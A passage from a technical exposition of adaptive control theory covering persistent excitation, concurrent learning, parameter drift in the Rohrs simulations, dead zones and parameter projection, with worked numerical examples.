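where the integral runs from 0 to k. If k grew without limit, the last term would at some point make the right side negative, whichever sign b has. So k stays bounded, and x tends to zero. The swings must grow fast enough: k sin √k qualifies, but k sin k does not, because its average stays bounded.

This controller can find the right sign only by trying both. With N(k) = k² cos k and the same starting point, x climbs to about 2.3 before decaying if b = 1, and to about 7.1 if b = −1. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) cites a more serious objection by Georgiou and Smith, who showed that such a controller is not robust to fast unmodelled dynamics, even for the simple plant y' = bu.

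The sign is often the easiest assumption to justify. An aileron's geometry determines which way it rolls the aircraft, and a small test input confirms that the wiring is not reversed. However, the sign can change in flight, because at high enough speed a flexible wing can twist so much that its ailerons act in reverse.

### Constant parameters

The proof replaces k̃' with k̂', which is correct only if k* is constant. If k* varies, V' becomes −2e² − k̃k*'/γ. The new term can be positive, and −2e² may not offset it because k̃ can be large while e is small.

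The tracking error still tends to zero after a single jump in a. Suppose the running example has settled with k̂ = 3 and e = 0, and a then jumps from 1 to 3, so that k* becomes 5. The proof starts again with V = 2/γ, and with γ = 1 the error stays below 2. V also stays bounded if k* moves gradually and eventually stops, because the formula for V' shows that √V can rise by at most the total distance k* travels, divided by √(2γ). If k* keeps wandering for ever, that distance has no limit, so this proof gives no finite bound on V, however slowly k* moves.

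The assumption of a constant parameter is easier to drop for regulation to zero. Let r = 0 and let a(t) vary in any way below an unknown ceiling ā. If the parameter error is measured from the constant ā + 2 instead of the moving a(t) + 2, the unchanged law k̂' = γx² gives V' = (a(t) − ā − 2)x², which is at most −2x². The gain rises until it is large enough for the worst case. This is the simplest instance of the congealed-variable method, which replaces a moving parameter in V with a fixed one. *Adaptive Event-triggered Control For Strict-feedback Systems With Time-varying Parameters* (2023) combines this method with backstepping. The substitution does not directly extend to tracking a nonzero command, because the difference between the moving and fixed parameters then multiplies a state that does not go to zero.

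If the input gain also varies and its sign is unknown, an ordinary Nussbaum function may fail, because the plant can respond more strongly when the controller pushes the wrong way than when it pushes the right way. *Adaptive Control with Global Exponential Stability for Parameter-Varying Nonlinear Systems* (2022) addresses this with enhanced Nussbaum functions, whose accumulated positive area repeatedly exceeds their accumulated negative area by any given factor, and vice versa.

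Engineers can estimate how fast parameters change by repeating identification tests over time and across operating conditions. An aircraft's mass changes gradually and predictably as it burns fuel, but structural damage is sudden, and tests on intact aircraft reveal little about it.

### Measuring only the output

So far the controller has measured every state. If it measures only an output y, the proof needs further assumptions about the plant's transfer function, the ratio of two polynomials that relates y to u. The poles are the roots of the denominator, and the zeros are the roots of the numerator. The order of the plant is the number of poles. The relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros, which is also how many times one must differentiate y before u appears.

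The standard controller that Annaswamy and Fradkov describe for this case passes u and y through stable filters and uses the filtered signals as its regressor. The filters need enough states that some fixed set of gains makes the closed loop match the reference model, so the designer must know the plant's order. The reference model must also have the same relative degree as the plant, because the output cannot respond to a command sooner than the plant allows.

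Exact matching also makes the controller cancel the plant's zeros, which is safe only if they are stable. Take the plant

y'' + 4y' + 4y = u' − u,

which has a zero at +1. The input u = eᵗ, with e here the base of natural logarithms, makes the right side zero. If y starts at rest it stays there while u grows without limit. A bounded output error therefore no longer implies a bounded input, and the last steps of the proof fail.

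The adaptive law θ̂' = −Γφ(eᵀPb) uses the error in every state, but the controller now has access to only the output error cᵀe, where c picks out the output. If P satisfies Pb = c, then eᵀPb equals the output error. By the Kalman–Yakubovich lemma, such a P exists when the model is strictly positive real, a stricter form of the condition that Parks used. For these plants, that requires relative degree one. For higher relative degrees, the augmented-error method adds a computed signal to the output error. Apart from decaying transients, this signal is zero while the parameter estimates are constant. When the estimates change, it compensates for the change so that the sum is again linear in the parameter error. High-order tuners are another method, which requires knowing the plant's relative degree but not its order. Both methods require stable zeros.

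Funnel control raises the feedback gain as the error approaches a prescribed boundary and uses no parameter estimates. Berger and colleagues still assume a known relative degree and stable internal dynamics, the nonlinear counterpart of stable zeros.

Some of these properties show up in simple tests. If a stable plant first moves in the wrong direction after a step input, it has an unstable zero. For example, an aircraft with a tail elevator can sink slightly before it climbs, because the force that raises the nose pushes the tail down. A plant that shows no such reversal may still have unstable zeros, since a pair of them need not produce one. To estimate the order, engineers fit models of increasing size to test data and stop when the fit no longer improves. To estimate the relative degree, they measure how steeply the response falls off at high frequencies. Both estimates hold only up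 to the frequency at which noise hides the response. An actuator lag or structural vibration above that frequency can change the true order and relative degree without appearing in the data.

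## Persistent excitation and parameter convergence

The tracking error can go to zero while the parameter estimates remain wrong, even when every assumption of the Lyapunov proof holds. Whether the estimates reach their ideal values depends on how the plant moves during adaptation.

### Tracking without learning

In the running example with r = 0, d = 0 and γ = 1, x² + (k̂ − 1)² is constant, so (x, k̂) moves along a circle centred on (0, 1) whose radius depends on the starting point. If k̂ starts at 0, the gain stops at about 2.41 when x starts at 1 and at about 3.24 when x starts at 2. The final gain therefore depends on the initial value of x as well as on the plant.

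The wrong gain does no harm while the command stays at zero, because any gain above 1 drives x to zero. If the command changes to r = 1 and the gain stays fixed at 2.41, x would settle at 1.41 instead of 1, so the tracking error returns and adaptation has to resume.

With a constant command r = 1, the gain converges to 3. The error equation is e' = −2e − k̃x, and e tends to zero. Barbalat's lemma, applied to e', shows that e' also tends to zero, so k̃x does too. Since x tends to 1, k̃ must tend to zero. With r = 0, x tends to zero instead, and k̃ can converge to any value that keeps the loop stable.

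The size of the command r also affects the speed of learning. Near the ideal gain, the slowest part of the error decays at the rate 1 − √(1 − γr²) when γr² < 1. With γ = 1, the parameter error takes about 7.5 units of time to shrink by a factor of 2.7 when r = 0.5, and about 200 units when r = 0.1.

### The excitation condition

With several parameters, the regressor must also vary in direction. A bounded regressor φ is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α for which

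∫φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI

over every window from t to t + T, where I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that for every unit vector w, the integral of (wᵀφ)² over the window is at least α. At a single instant, φφᵀ contains information about only one direction in parameter space, just as one equation cannot determine two unknowns. Over a window, different directions can add up to cover the whole space.

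In the running example, φ is x. With r = 1, x² approaches 1, so its integral over every later window of length 1 is about 1. With r = 0, k̂' equals x², so the integral of x² over all time is the total rise in k̂, which is 2.41. Because this total is finite, the integral over a window of fixed length approaches 0 for later windows, and no positive α is a lower bound for all of them.

Persistent excitation makes convergence exponential. Since V' = −eᵀQe, the Lyapunov function V can level off only while e stays near zero. If e stays near zero throughout a window, θ̃ᵀφ must too, because it would otherwise drive e away from zero. Under persistent excitation, θ̃ᵀφ can stay small for a whole window only if θ̃ is small. V therefore decreases by at least a fixed fraction in each window. This argument also needs a bound on how fast φ changes, because the plant would average out a very rapid oscillation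 in θ̃ᵀφ, with little effect on e.

Boyd and Sastry (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control*, credit several researchers of the 1970s with proving that the tracking and parameter errors converge exponentially if and only if the regressor is persistently exciting. The usual Lyapunov function V does not give the convergence rate directly, because its derivative V' contains no term in the parameter error θ̃. Malisoff, in *Tracking and Parameter Identification for Model Reference Adaptive Control*, constructs Lyapunov functions that decrease whenever either error is nonzero, and computes explicit rates from them. The method requires a modified adaptive law and a known interval for each unknown parameter.

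### Counting frequencies

A designer cannot check the persistent excitation condition on φ in advance, because φ contains signals from inside a loop with an unknown plant. Boyd and Sastry replaced those signals with the ones that would occur if the parameters were ideal. The difference between the two sets of signals has finite energy, so it does not affect long-run averages. The ideal signals are the command passed through a stable linear filter, so the condition on φ becomes a condition on the command.

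Their theorem covers a linear plant of order n with a measured output and 2n adjustable parameters, and commands whose long-run averages exist. The errors converge to zero exponentially unless the command's spectrum consists of fewer than 2n lines. A nonzero constant counts as one line and a sinusoid as two, because a real sinusoid at frequency ω also has a line at −ω. A constant plus one sinusoid is therefore enough for three parameters.

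The plant x' = x + 3u from Zhao's tutorial shows how a command with too few spectral lines can leave the gains away from their ideal values. The model is xm' = −4xm + 4r, and the controller u = k̂_x x + k̂_r r has ideal gains of −5/3 and 4/3. A constant command has only one spectral line, but the controller has two parameters. For x to settle at the model's value, the gains need only add up to −1/3. Gains of −1 and 2/3 meet this condition and give x' = −2x + 2r. With these gains, the plant tracks a constant command with no steady-state error but takes twice as long as the model to respond to a new one.

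Control theorists call this partial excitation. Boyd and Sastry proved that when the input has k spectral lines and k is less than 2n, the parameters approach the set where the plant matches the model at those k frequencies. The set has dimension 2n − k, so here it is a straight line. The theorem does not guarantee that the parameters settle at a point on it.

A single sinusoid has enough spectral lines for this plant, but the number of lines does not determine how fast the gains converge. Once the plant follows the model, the command r = sin t produces an x that lags r by only 14 degrees, so the two entries of the regressor φ are nearly equal. The smallest eigenvalue of the cycle average of φφᵀ measures how much information the signals carry about the combination of gains that is hardest to identify. It is about 0.014 for sin t and 0.095, more than six times as large, for sin 4t, where the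 lag is 45 degrees.

Boyd and Sastry observe that only very special commands fail the test, although these include constants and single sinusoids, which are common in textbook analysis. Constants are also common in practice. For example, an aircraft in cruise or a reactor at a fixed temperature may have a nearly constant command for hours.

### Excitation as curvature

Patil (2026), in *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow*, restates the condition in the language of optimization. Suppose the controller can measure y = θ*ᵀφ without noise. The loss that a parameter value θ accumulates over a window is

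J(θ) = ½∫(θᵀφ − y)² dτ.

The loss over a time window has the matrix of second derivatives ∫φφᵀ dτ, which also appears in the excitation condition. A function is α-strongly convex if its second derivative is at least α in every direction, so persistent excitation with constants T and α holds exactly when the loss over every window of length T is α-strongly convex.

In the two-gain example, a constant command of 1 produces a regressor that settles at (1, 1). Raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount then leaves the loss unchanged, so its minimum is a line of parameter values. A varying command makes the loss curve upwards along that line.

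Patil's two-line proof does not establish a new convergence result, but the restatement helps separate information from other influences on the estimate. A designer can make the loss strongly convex by adding a penalty on the size of θ. The penalty selects one value of θ, even though others still fit the data equally well. Restricting θ to a known set excludes some of these values but adds no information about the rest.

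If the measurements contain Gaussian noise of known variance, dividing the same matrix by that variance gives the Fisher information, which limits the precision of any unbiased estimate. If a window of data contains no information about some direction in parameter space, a faster adaptive law cannot supply it.

### The price of excitation

When an adaptive controller keeps the plant exactly where its operator wants it, its gain may stop adapting. In the running example, an operator who wants x at zero could set r = 0.1 to keep the gain converging, but x would then stay at 0.1. With γ = 1, the gain would still converge very slowly. Raising γ to 100 would make it converge two hundred times faster, but a later command of r = 1 would then cause an oscillation that takes many cycles to die out.

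On an aircraft, deliberate excitation means moving the control surfaces when the flight does not require it. Chowdhary and Johnson (2011), in *A Singular Value Maximizing Data Recording Algorithm for Concurrent Learning*, note that this may be infeasible or take more energy than the application allows. Persistent excitation must also hold over all future time windows, so no one can confirm during operation that the condition is met.

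The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 under the name dual control. An input to an uncertain plant must probe it so that the controller can learn, but must also be cautious enough to control it well in the meantime. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare these two roles to exploration and exploitation in machine learning. They put bounded behaviour before learning, which is sound for safety but gives up benefits of convergence. In the 2010 doctoral thesis *Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without persistency of excitation*, Chowdhary points out that conventional adaptive controllers often improve little when they repeat the same command. Excitation also prevents bursting, a sudden loss of good tracking after a long quiet period.

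### Learning from stored data

In the run with r = 0, the initial motion contains enough information to find k*, but the adaptive law uses each measurement only as it arrives. Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Estimation in Adaptive Control of Time-Varying Systems*, call a regressor finitely exciting if the excitation inequality holds on at least one interval. Concurrent learning, which Girish Chowdhary and Eric Johnson developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology, stores selected measurements and reuses them, so that finite excitation is enough for the parameter estimates to converge.

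At a chosen moment the controller records x_j, u_j and an estimate of the derivative x_j'. If there is no disturbance, the plant's equation gives

y_j = x_j' + 2x_j − u_j = k*x_j.

The difference k̂x_j − y_j then equals k̃x_j, the parameter error multiplied by a known number. The new adaptive law adds a correction for each stored point,

k̂' = γxe − γc Σ x_j(k̂x_j − y_j),

where c is a positive weight. With the same V as before,

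V' = −2e² − c(Σx_j²)k̃².

The added term is negative whenever the gain is wrong, even after x has decayed to zero. Suppose the controller stores one point at the start of the run with r = 0, where x = 1, u = 0 and x' = 1, so that y = 3. With γ = c = 1, V starts at 5 and V' is at most −2V, so after five units of time the gain is within about 0.02 of 3.

For several parameters, the law becomes

θ̂' = −Γφ(eᵀPb) − cΓ Σ φ_j(φ_jᵀθ̂ − y_j),

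and with G = Σφ_jφ_jᵀ the Lyapunov function obeys

V' = −eᵀQe − 2cθ̃ᵀGθ̃.

The new term is negative for every nonzero θ̃ exactly when the stored regressors satisfy the rank condition, meaning that they include as many linearly independent vectors as there are parameters. *Concurrent learning-based approximate optimal regulation* (2013) explains that this condition is practical because excitation over a finite period can satisfy it and the controller can verify it online using only past data. If the stored regressors span only some directions, the new term is zero in the others, and the guarantee of convergence is again only partial.

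Chowdhary and Johnson state that the rate of convergence is proportional to the smallest singular value of G, which for this matrix is also its smallest eigenvalue. The formula for V' supports this only until the parameter error decays faster than the tracking error. After that, increasing this eigenvalue no longer improves the guaranteed rate.

A 40-second simulation compared three ways of choosing which data points to store. It modeled wing rock, a rolling oscillation that asymmetric stalling causes in agile aircraft. The uncertainty consisted of known functions of roll angle and roll rate, multiplied by six unknown constants. Without stored data, the estimates of these constants stopped changing at wrong values once the aircraft stopped rolling.

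| Rule for the memory | Smallest singular value of G at the end | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fill once and never replace | 0.0265 | Approached the true values but were still well off at 40 seconds |
| Replace the oldest point | 0.0980 | Came closer |
| Replace a point only if the smallest singular value rises | 0.3519 | Converged within 20 seconds |

### Derivatives and their errors

The method's weak point is that it needs the derivative x_j', which few sensors measure directly. Chowdhary and Johnson estimate it with a smoother that uses measurements from before and after the recorded moment, which is possible because the controller can process a stored point after a delay. This is more accurate than estimating the current derivative from past data alone, but some error remains.

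If the estimate is too high by δ, a single stored point pulls the gain towards 3 + δ/x_j. For δ = 0.2, this is 3.2 if x_j was 1 and 5 if x_j was 0.1. A disturbance at the moment of recording has the same effect. The errors then converge only to a neighbourhood of zero, which is larger when the data are weak.

Parikh, Kamalapurkar and Dixon (2015), in *Integral Concurrent Learning*, remove the need for derivatives. Integrating the plant's equation over a short interval replaces x' with the change in x, which the sensor measures. In the running example,

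x(t_j) − x(t_j − h) + 2∫x dτ − ∫u dτ = k*∫x dτ,

where h is the length of the interval. The controller stores the left side in place of y_j and ∫x dτ in place of x_j, and the rest of the law is unchanged. Finite excitation is still enough for convergence. Integration averages out rapid noise, but a steady disturbance still biases the result, and an interval that spans a full cycle of an oscillation about zero yields almost no information.

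### Flight tests

Chowdhary and Johnson flew concurrent learning on the GTMax, an unmanned helicopter based on the Yamaha RMAX, and reported the results in *Flight Test Validation of a Neural Network based Long Term Learning Adaptive Flight Controller*. The helicopter repeatedly flew an oval at 50 feet per second (about 15 metres per second). On the first two laps, the commanded acceleration was 30 feet per second squared, which drove the main rotor's lift control to its limit in the turns, but the error in forward speed was still smaller on the second lap. The remaining laps used 20 feet per second squared, and the tracking error was clearly lower than in a comparison flight that adapted to current data only.

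In gentler tests with repeated forward steps, some of the weights appeared to settle, and the tracking error fell modestly from one step to the next. The conventional adaptive controller had already been tuned extensively, which left little room for improvement. During the ovals, the weights oscillated less than they did without stored data but did not converge. They did not clearly converge during an aggressive reversal of direction either.

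These flights support the claim that stored data can improve tracking without destabilizing a real aircraft, but they are weaker evidence for exponential convergence. The adaptive element was a neural network with adjustable hidden weights, for which the accompanying proof guarantees only bounded errors. The law also differed from the one above by confining stored-data corrections to directions the current update did not use, so that old data could not slow the response to new data. The comparisons rest on a few flights, and the authors call their measure of overall error rudimentary.

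A later experiment at MIT tested a larger mismatch. In *Rapid Transfer Of Controllers Between UAVs Using Learning-Based Adaptive Control*, Chowdhary, Wu and colleagues used position-control gains tuned for a 316-gram quadrotor unchanged on a 96-gram one. The smaller quadrotor tracked poorly with these gains alone, but concurrent learning improved its tracking over five sets of three figure-of-eight manoeuvres. The team reduced the adaptation gains after each set. The deterministic theory allows constant gains, but when measurements are noisy, constant gains can keep the estimates moving or make them oscillate.

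### Stale data and forgetting

Stored data describe the plant as it was when the controller recorded them, so even accurate data can prevent perfect tracking after the plant changes. In the earlier example, where a jumps from 1 to 3 and k* rises to 5, the ordinary law uses no stored data and recovers perfect tracking. If the memory still holds points from before the jump, they keep pulling k̂ towards the old value of 3. With r = 1 and cΣx_j² = 1, the loop settles at k̂ = 4.18 and x = 1.70, while the model settles at 1. With ten times the weight on the old data, x settles at 3.09.

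Chowdhary and Johnson recommend starting with an empty memory when changes to the plant make earlier data inapplicable. The controller must then detect the change. Replacing the oldest point removes stale data gradually, as long as new points keep qualifying for storage. The rule that performed best in the wing-rock simulation is the riskiest when the plant changes, because it keeps an old point until a new one raises the smallest singular value. If the aircraft's dynamics changed during a vigorous manoeuvre and it then flew gently, the stale points could stay indefinitely. The simulation did not test this, since its plant never changed.

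A forgetting factor discards old data by age instead. The controller gives a measurement of age s the weight exp(−λs), where λ is the forgetting rate. With λ = 0.1, a measurement loses 90% of its weight in 23 units of time. Patil notes that recursive least squares, a standard estimator that weights each correction by the information gathered so far, converges exponentially with forgetting if the excitation is persistent. But without excitation, the estimator discards old information and gains none to replace it. Its adaptation gain is the inverse of the remaining information, so after 50 units of time without excitation at λ = 0.1, the gain is about 150 times larger, and a little noise can then change the estimates greatly.

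Faster forgetting lets the controller respond sooner to a change in the plant, but it also discards information during periods of low excitation and leaves estimates that fit only the latest manoeuvre. A good value of the forgetting factor λ exists only if informative data arrive more often than the plant changes.

Gaudio and colleagues avoid a forgetting factor by adjusting a matrix of adaptation gains. The gains fall in directions where recent data have been informative and rise elsewhere, up to a fixed limit that prevents runaway growth. Their analysis allows the ideal parameters to vary if the designer knows bounds on their size and rate of change. During excitation, the errors approach a bounded region exponentially fast, and they remain bounded when excitation stops. The errors need not converge to zero, because the ideal parameters may keep changing.

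## How parameters drift under disturbances and unmodelled dynamics

The Lyapunov proof for the running example assumed that no disturbance acts on the plant and that the input acts without lag. A small constant disturbance can make the gain rise without limit, and if the actuator also lags slightly, the rising gain eventually makes the loop unstable.

### A gain that keeps rising

Take the example with r = 0, γ = 1 and d = 0.5, and measure time in seconds. The model rests at zero, so e = x and the adaptive law is k̂' = x². With the extra term from the disturbance, V' = −2e² + ed is positive whenever e lies between 0 and 0.25, so the Lyapunov proof no longer rules out growth. To find out what the gain does, look at the plant, x' = −(k̂ − 1)x + d. While k̂ changes slowly, x stays close to d/(k̂ − 1), and the adaptive law becomes

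k̂' ≈ d²/(k̂ − 1)².

Multiplying both sides by 3(k̂ − 1)² turns the left side into the rate of change of (k̂ − 1)³ and the right side into the constant 3d². So (k̂ − 1)³ grows roughly as 3d²t. If k̂ starts at its ideal value of 3, it reaches about 4.8 after one minute and 8.7 after ten. Control theorists use the term parameter drift for this slow, unbounded movement of the estimates, which comes from disturbances and not from information about the plant.

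In the idealized plant the drift does no harm, because every gain above 1 is stable. Now suppose that the input passes through two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds each, which the designer left out of the model. For a fixed gain, the motion of the loop depends on the roots of

(s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + k̂ = 0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k̂ − 1).

A cubic with positive coefficients gives a stable loop exactly when the product of the middle two coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here that means 0.152 > 0.01(k̂ − 1), or k̂ < 16.2. The drifting gain reaches this limit when 3d²t = 15.2³, after about 4,700 seconds, or 78 minutes. From then on, any small disturbance can start a growing oscillation, which raises the gain further because x² is never negative.

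This is not visible in the measured error, which falls from about 0.25 to 0.033 over those 78 minutes because a higher gain suppresses the disturbance better. The input also settles towards a harmless −0.5, so an engineer watching both would think the controller was improving. A short test would not expose the problem either, because the time to instability is proportional to 1/d². With a disturbance of 0.05, instability would take more than five days to appear.

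The gain can grow without bound even when the disturbance tends to zero. In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen constructs such a disturbance for this same plant, and the state also tends to zero.

Sensor noise can be worse than a constant disturbance on the plant. Suppose mains hum at 60 cycles per second, with an amplitude of 0.1, contaminates the measurement of x. The plant is too slow to respond to the hum, so it appears unchanged in both measured x and measured e. Their product averages 0.005, so the gain climbs at 0.005 per second without slowing down, and would go from 3 to 16.2 in 44 minutes.

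### The Rohrs simulations

Charles Rohrs, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three colleagues there made these weaknesses famous. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) argued in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that none of the established adaptive algorithms they examined could be used with confidence. After others pointed out errors in the simulations, the group corrected them in a 1983 report, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, and published the final version in 1985 under the same title.

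The designer in their example assumes a first-order plant, 2/(s + 1). The real plant also contains the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), a pair of well-damped poles about fifteen times faster. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the controller u = k_y y + k_r r adapts both gains, with adaptation gains of 1. If the design model were exact, the ideal gains would be k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. The simulations start from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, where the real loop is stable. With fixed gains, the loop stays stable until k_y falls to −17.0, by the same cubic test as above.

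| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability in 20 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output appears to settle; unstable within 560 seconds |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Output settles for a long time; unstable within 1,120 seconds |

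Rohrs and colleagues traced all of this to the way adaptive laws multiply an error by a measured signal and integrate the product. If the error and the signal both contain a sinusoid of the same frequency, with amplitudes a and c and a phase difference φ, the product has the average ½ac cos φ. Unless that average is zero, its integral grows steadily with time. A bounded error can therefore produce unbounded parameters, so the group described the adaptation mechanism as having infinite gain.

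In the fourth and fifth runs, this growth is parameter drift, as in the running example, and both runs end when k_y has moved so far that the feedback itself is unstable. In the first run, the loop becomes violently unstable while the parameters are still well inside the range that is safe for fixed gains. The controller multiplies the growing parameters by the measured signals again, so the input at 16.1 radians per second also grows. The plant delays its response at that frequency by half a cycle, so corrections push in the wrong direction and amplify the oscillation.

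The group also tried fast poles with less damping and a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t. The parameters drifted more slowly, but a smaller drift was enough to cause instability, so it took about as long as in the fourth run. They observed that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, which agrees with the formula for the running example.

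### Excitation and the choice of frequencies

In a commentary published with the 1985 paper, Åström accepted the simulations but not the explanation. The controller adjusts two gains, and as in Zhao's example, a constant command determines only their sum, which must be 0.5 in this design model. The starting values satisfy this condition almost exactly, and so does every other point on a line that runs past k_y = −17. The data do not fix the gains at one point on the line, so a disturbance can push them along it. Åström supported this argument with an averaging analysis, and *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) likewise gives excitation a major role.

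The averaged equations have a line of equilibria when the command is constant but only one equilibrium when it is a sinusoid. The position and stability of that equilibrium depend on the frequency, which is why 8 radians per second was harmless and 16.1 was not. At 8, the real plant matches the reference model when k_y is about −5.1 and k_r about 1.3, well inside the stable range. At 16.1, the only matching pair has k_y = −17.0, where the loop is on the verge of oscillating by itself. Both commands are rich enough for two parameters by Boyd and Sastry's frequency count, but that count assumes a correct plant model, and the first-order model is badly wrong at 16.1.

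Åström concluded that the command must excite the plant at frequencies where the model is good, and strongly enough to outweigh noise and high-frequency signals. If the command may not do this, the controller can monitor the excitation and either add its own test signals or stop adapting.

The running example shows how much excitation this takes. With d = 0.5 and a constant positive command r, the gain settles at 3 + d/r, where x equals r. For r = 1 that is 3.5, which is slightly wrong but safe. For r = 0.1 it is 8, and for r = 0.03 it is 19.7, which exceeds the limit that the actuator lags impose. If r = −0.1, the command and the disturbance have opposite signs and the gain has no resting point. It passes 16.2 after about 48 minutes, sooner than with no command.

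Rohrs and colleagues conceded part of the point in 1985. They credited Anderson with the idea that sufficient excitation makes the ideal loop exponentially stable, so that it tolerates some disturbance and modelling error, but warned that the tolerable amount may be extremely small. They also softened their 1983 judgement that the existing algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods, and now allowed their use where a backup controller or another safeguard could guarantee stability. In the same year, Rohrs and Åström co-wrote the report *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

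Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the example as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, but concedes that practitioners had good reason to distrust them. That reason remains despite the replies, because a designer can sometimes choose the command but not the disturbance, and a plant held at a set point gets little excitation. The example has since become a standard test for new adaptive laws, and was later used in flight as well.

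### Drift without any disturbance

In *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control*, Ioannou and Kokotovic (1984) listed parameter drift and overly fast adaptation among five ways an adaptive loop can become unstable. In *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) proved that parameters can drift away even when there is no disturbance, the regressor is persistently exciting and the adaptation gain is arbitrarily small.

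Let H be the transfer function from the product k̃φ to the error it causes, with the sign reversed. In the running example, the adaptive law then moves the parameter error according to

k̃' = −γφH[φk̃].

If γ is small, k̃ hardly changes during one cycle of φ, so only the average of the right side matters. For a sinusoidal φ with amplitude c and frequency ω, this average is −γ(c²/2)k̃ Re H(jω), where Re H(jω) is the part of the response in step with the input. The parameter error shrinks if Re H(jω) is positive and grows if it is negative.

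The classical proofs require H to be strictly positive real, which makes Re H positive at every frequency. The example satisfies this without the actuator lags, since H = 1/(s + 2). With the two lags of a tenth of a second and a gain near 3, Re H is positive only below about 3.2 radians per second, so H is no longer strictly positive real. Every real plant has some such lag. A regressor at 5 radians per second would then drive the gain away from 3, and a smaller γ would only slow the drift.

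When φ contains several frequencies, their contributions add up. Kokotovic and colleagues showed that slow adaptation is stable if the signal energy, weighted by |Re H|, is greater at frequencies where Re H is positive than at those where it is negative. In the lagged example, Re H is 0.46 at 1 radian per second and −0.18 at 5, so the faster component causes instability only if it carries more than about two and a half times the energy of the slower one. This condition quantifies Åström's advice to excite the plant at low frequencies.

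The criterion also suggests a remedy, a filter that reduces the weight of the harmful frequencies in the adaptive law, but the designer has to know roughly where those frequencies lie. The theorem is also local. It treats the regressor as given, but in an adaptive loop the regressor depends on the parameters, so the result holds only near a motion that is already well behaved.

### The dead zone

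The simplest remedy for drift is to stop adapting when the error is so small that the disturbance alone could account for it. Alternatives include projection, which confines the parameters to a chosen set, and leakage, which pulls them back towards a fixed value. With a dead zone, the law in the example becomes

k̂' = γxe if |e| > ε, and k̂' = 0 otherwise.

If the disturbance never exceeds D in size, then V' ≤ −2|e|(|e| − D/2), which is negative whenever |e| is above D/2, so we choose the threshold ε = D/2. V then falls whenever the error is outside the dead zone. The gain k̂ is constant inside the zone, and |e| is the same when the error leaves as when it entered, so V also returns to its value at entry. The gain therefore stays bounded. With D = 0.5 the threshold is 0.25, and a gain that starts at 3 with the plant at rest never changes, because the disturbance cannot push the error past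 0.25.

This argument requires a known bound on the disturbance. With a constant disturbance and r = 0, drift continues until the error falls to ε, at k̂ = 1 + d/ε. If the designer chooses ε = 0.25 and the disturbance is 4, the gain rises toward 17, which is too high for the lagged loop. For the sensor hum, any threshold well below its amplitude of 0.1 fails altogether, because a higher gain does not reduce the hum. Unmodelled dynamics are harder to bound in advance than noise, because the error they cause grows with the signals in the loop, which the proof is supposed to bound.

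A large threshold reduces accuracy even when there is no disturbance. With r = 1, d = 0 and ε = 0.25, the gain can stop anywhere from 2.6 to 3.67, leaving a permanent error of up to 0.25 between the plant and the model. The original law would have removed that error. *Robust adaptive control* (2025), a book from the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, describes robustness to disturbances without loss of asymptotic performance as a problem that had been open for 40 years. Its solution combines a dead zone in the adaptive law with nonlinear damping in the controller.

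## Parameter projection

A dead zone prevents drift only if the designer knows how large the disturbance can be. Parameter projection instead requires the designer to know enough about the ideal parameter to choose a convex set that contains it. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays in the set. The designer then modifies the adaptive law near the edge of the set to keep the estimates from leaving.

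### The projection operator

The simplest projection acts only at the boundary, where it removes any outward motion. The estimate's rate of change therefore jumps at the boundary, so the standard theorems guaranteeing a unique solution to a differential equation do not apply. Pomet and Praly (1992), in *Adaptive Nonlinear Regulation*, introduced a smooth projection that removes the outward motion gradually. Their main concern was keeping the estimate within the set of parameter values for which their feedback law existed, rather than preventing drift. The controller could not have computed an input from an estimate outside that set.

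Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy (2012), in *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems*, give the form that later work commonly uses. It starts from a convex function f of the parameters. The inner set consists of the points where f ≤ 0, and the larger outer set of those where f ≤ 1. If both sets are balls around zero, a suitable function is

f(θ) = (‖θ‖² − ϑ²)/(2εϑ + ε²),

which is 0 where the length of θ is ϑ and 1 where it is ϑ + ε. (Gibson, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2012), in *Adaptive Systems with Closed–loop Reference Models*, print a minus sign in the denominator, which does not fit the outer limit ϑ + ε in the same paper.)

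Let y be the direction in which the unmodified law would move the estimate, such as xe in the running example. The new law is θ̂' = γ Proj(θ̂, y), where

Proj(θ̂, y) = y − f ∇f(∇fᵀy)/‖∇f‖² if f > 0 and ∇fᵀy > 0,

and Proj(θ̂, y) = y otherwise. The gradient ∇f points straight outwards, so the subtracted term is the outward component of y multiplied by f. The operator removes none of this component at the edge of the inner set, half of it where f = 1/2, and all of it at the edge of the outer set. It does not affect motion inwards or along the boundary.

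For a single gain, the operator multiplies the speed of any outward motion by 1 − f. With ϑ = 9 and ε = 1, a gain of 9.5 increases at about half the normal speed but decreases at full speed.

### Why the estimates stay bounded

When the projection is active, f changes at the rate

∇fᵀθ̂' = γ(1 − f)∇fᵀy,

which is zero at f = 1. An estimate that starts in the outer set therefore never leaves it. The calculation contains no equation for the plant, so it holds even if the plant is unstable or has lags that the designer left out.

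Projection must also not disturb the cancellation in the Lyapunov proof. With V = e²/2 + k̃²/(2γ), the running example now gives

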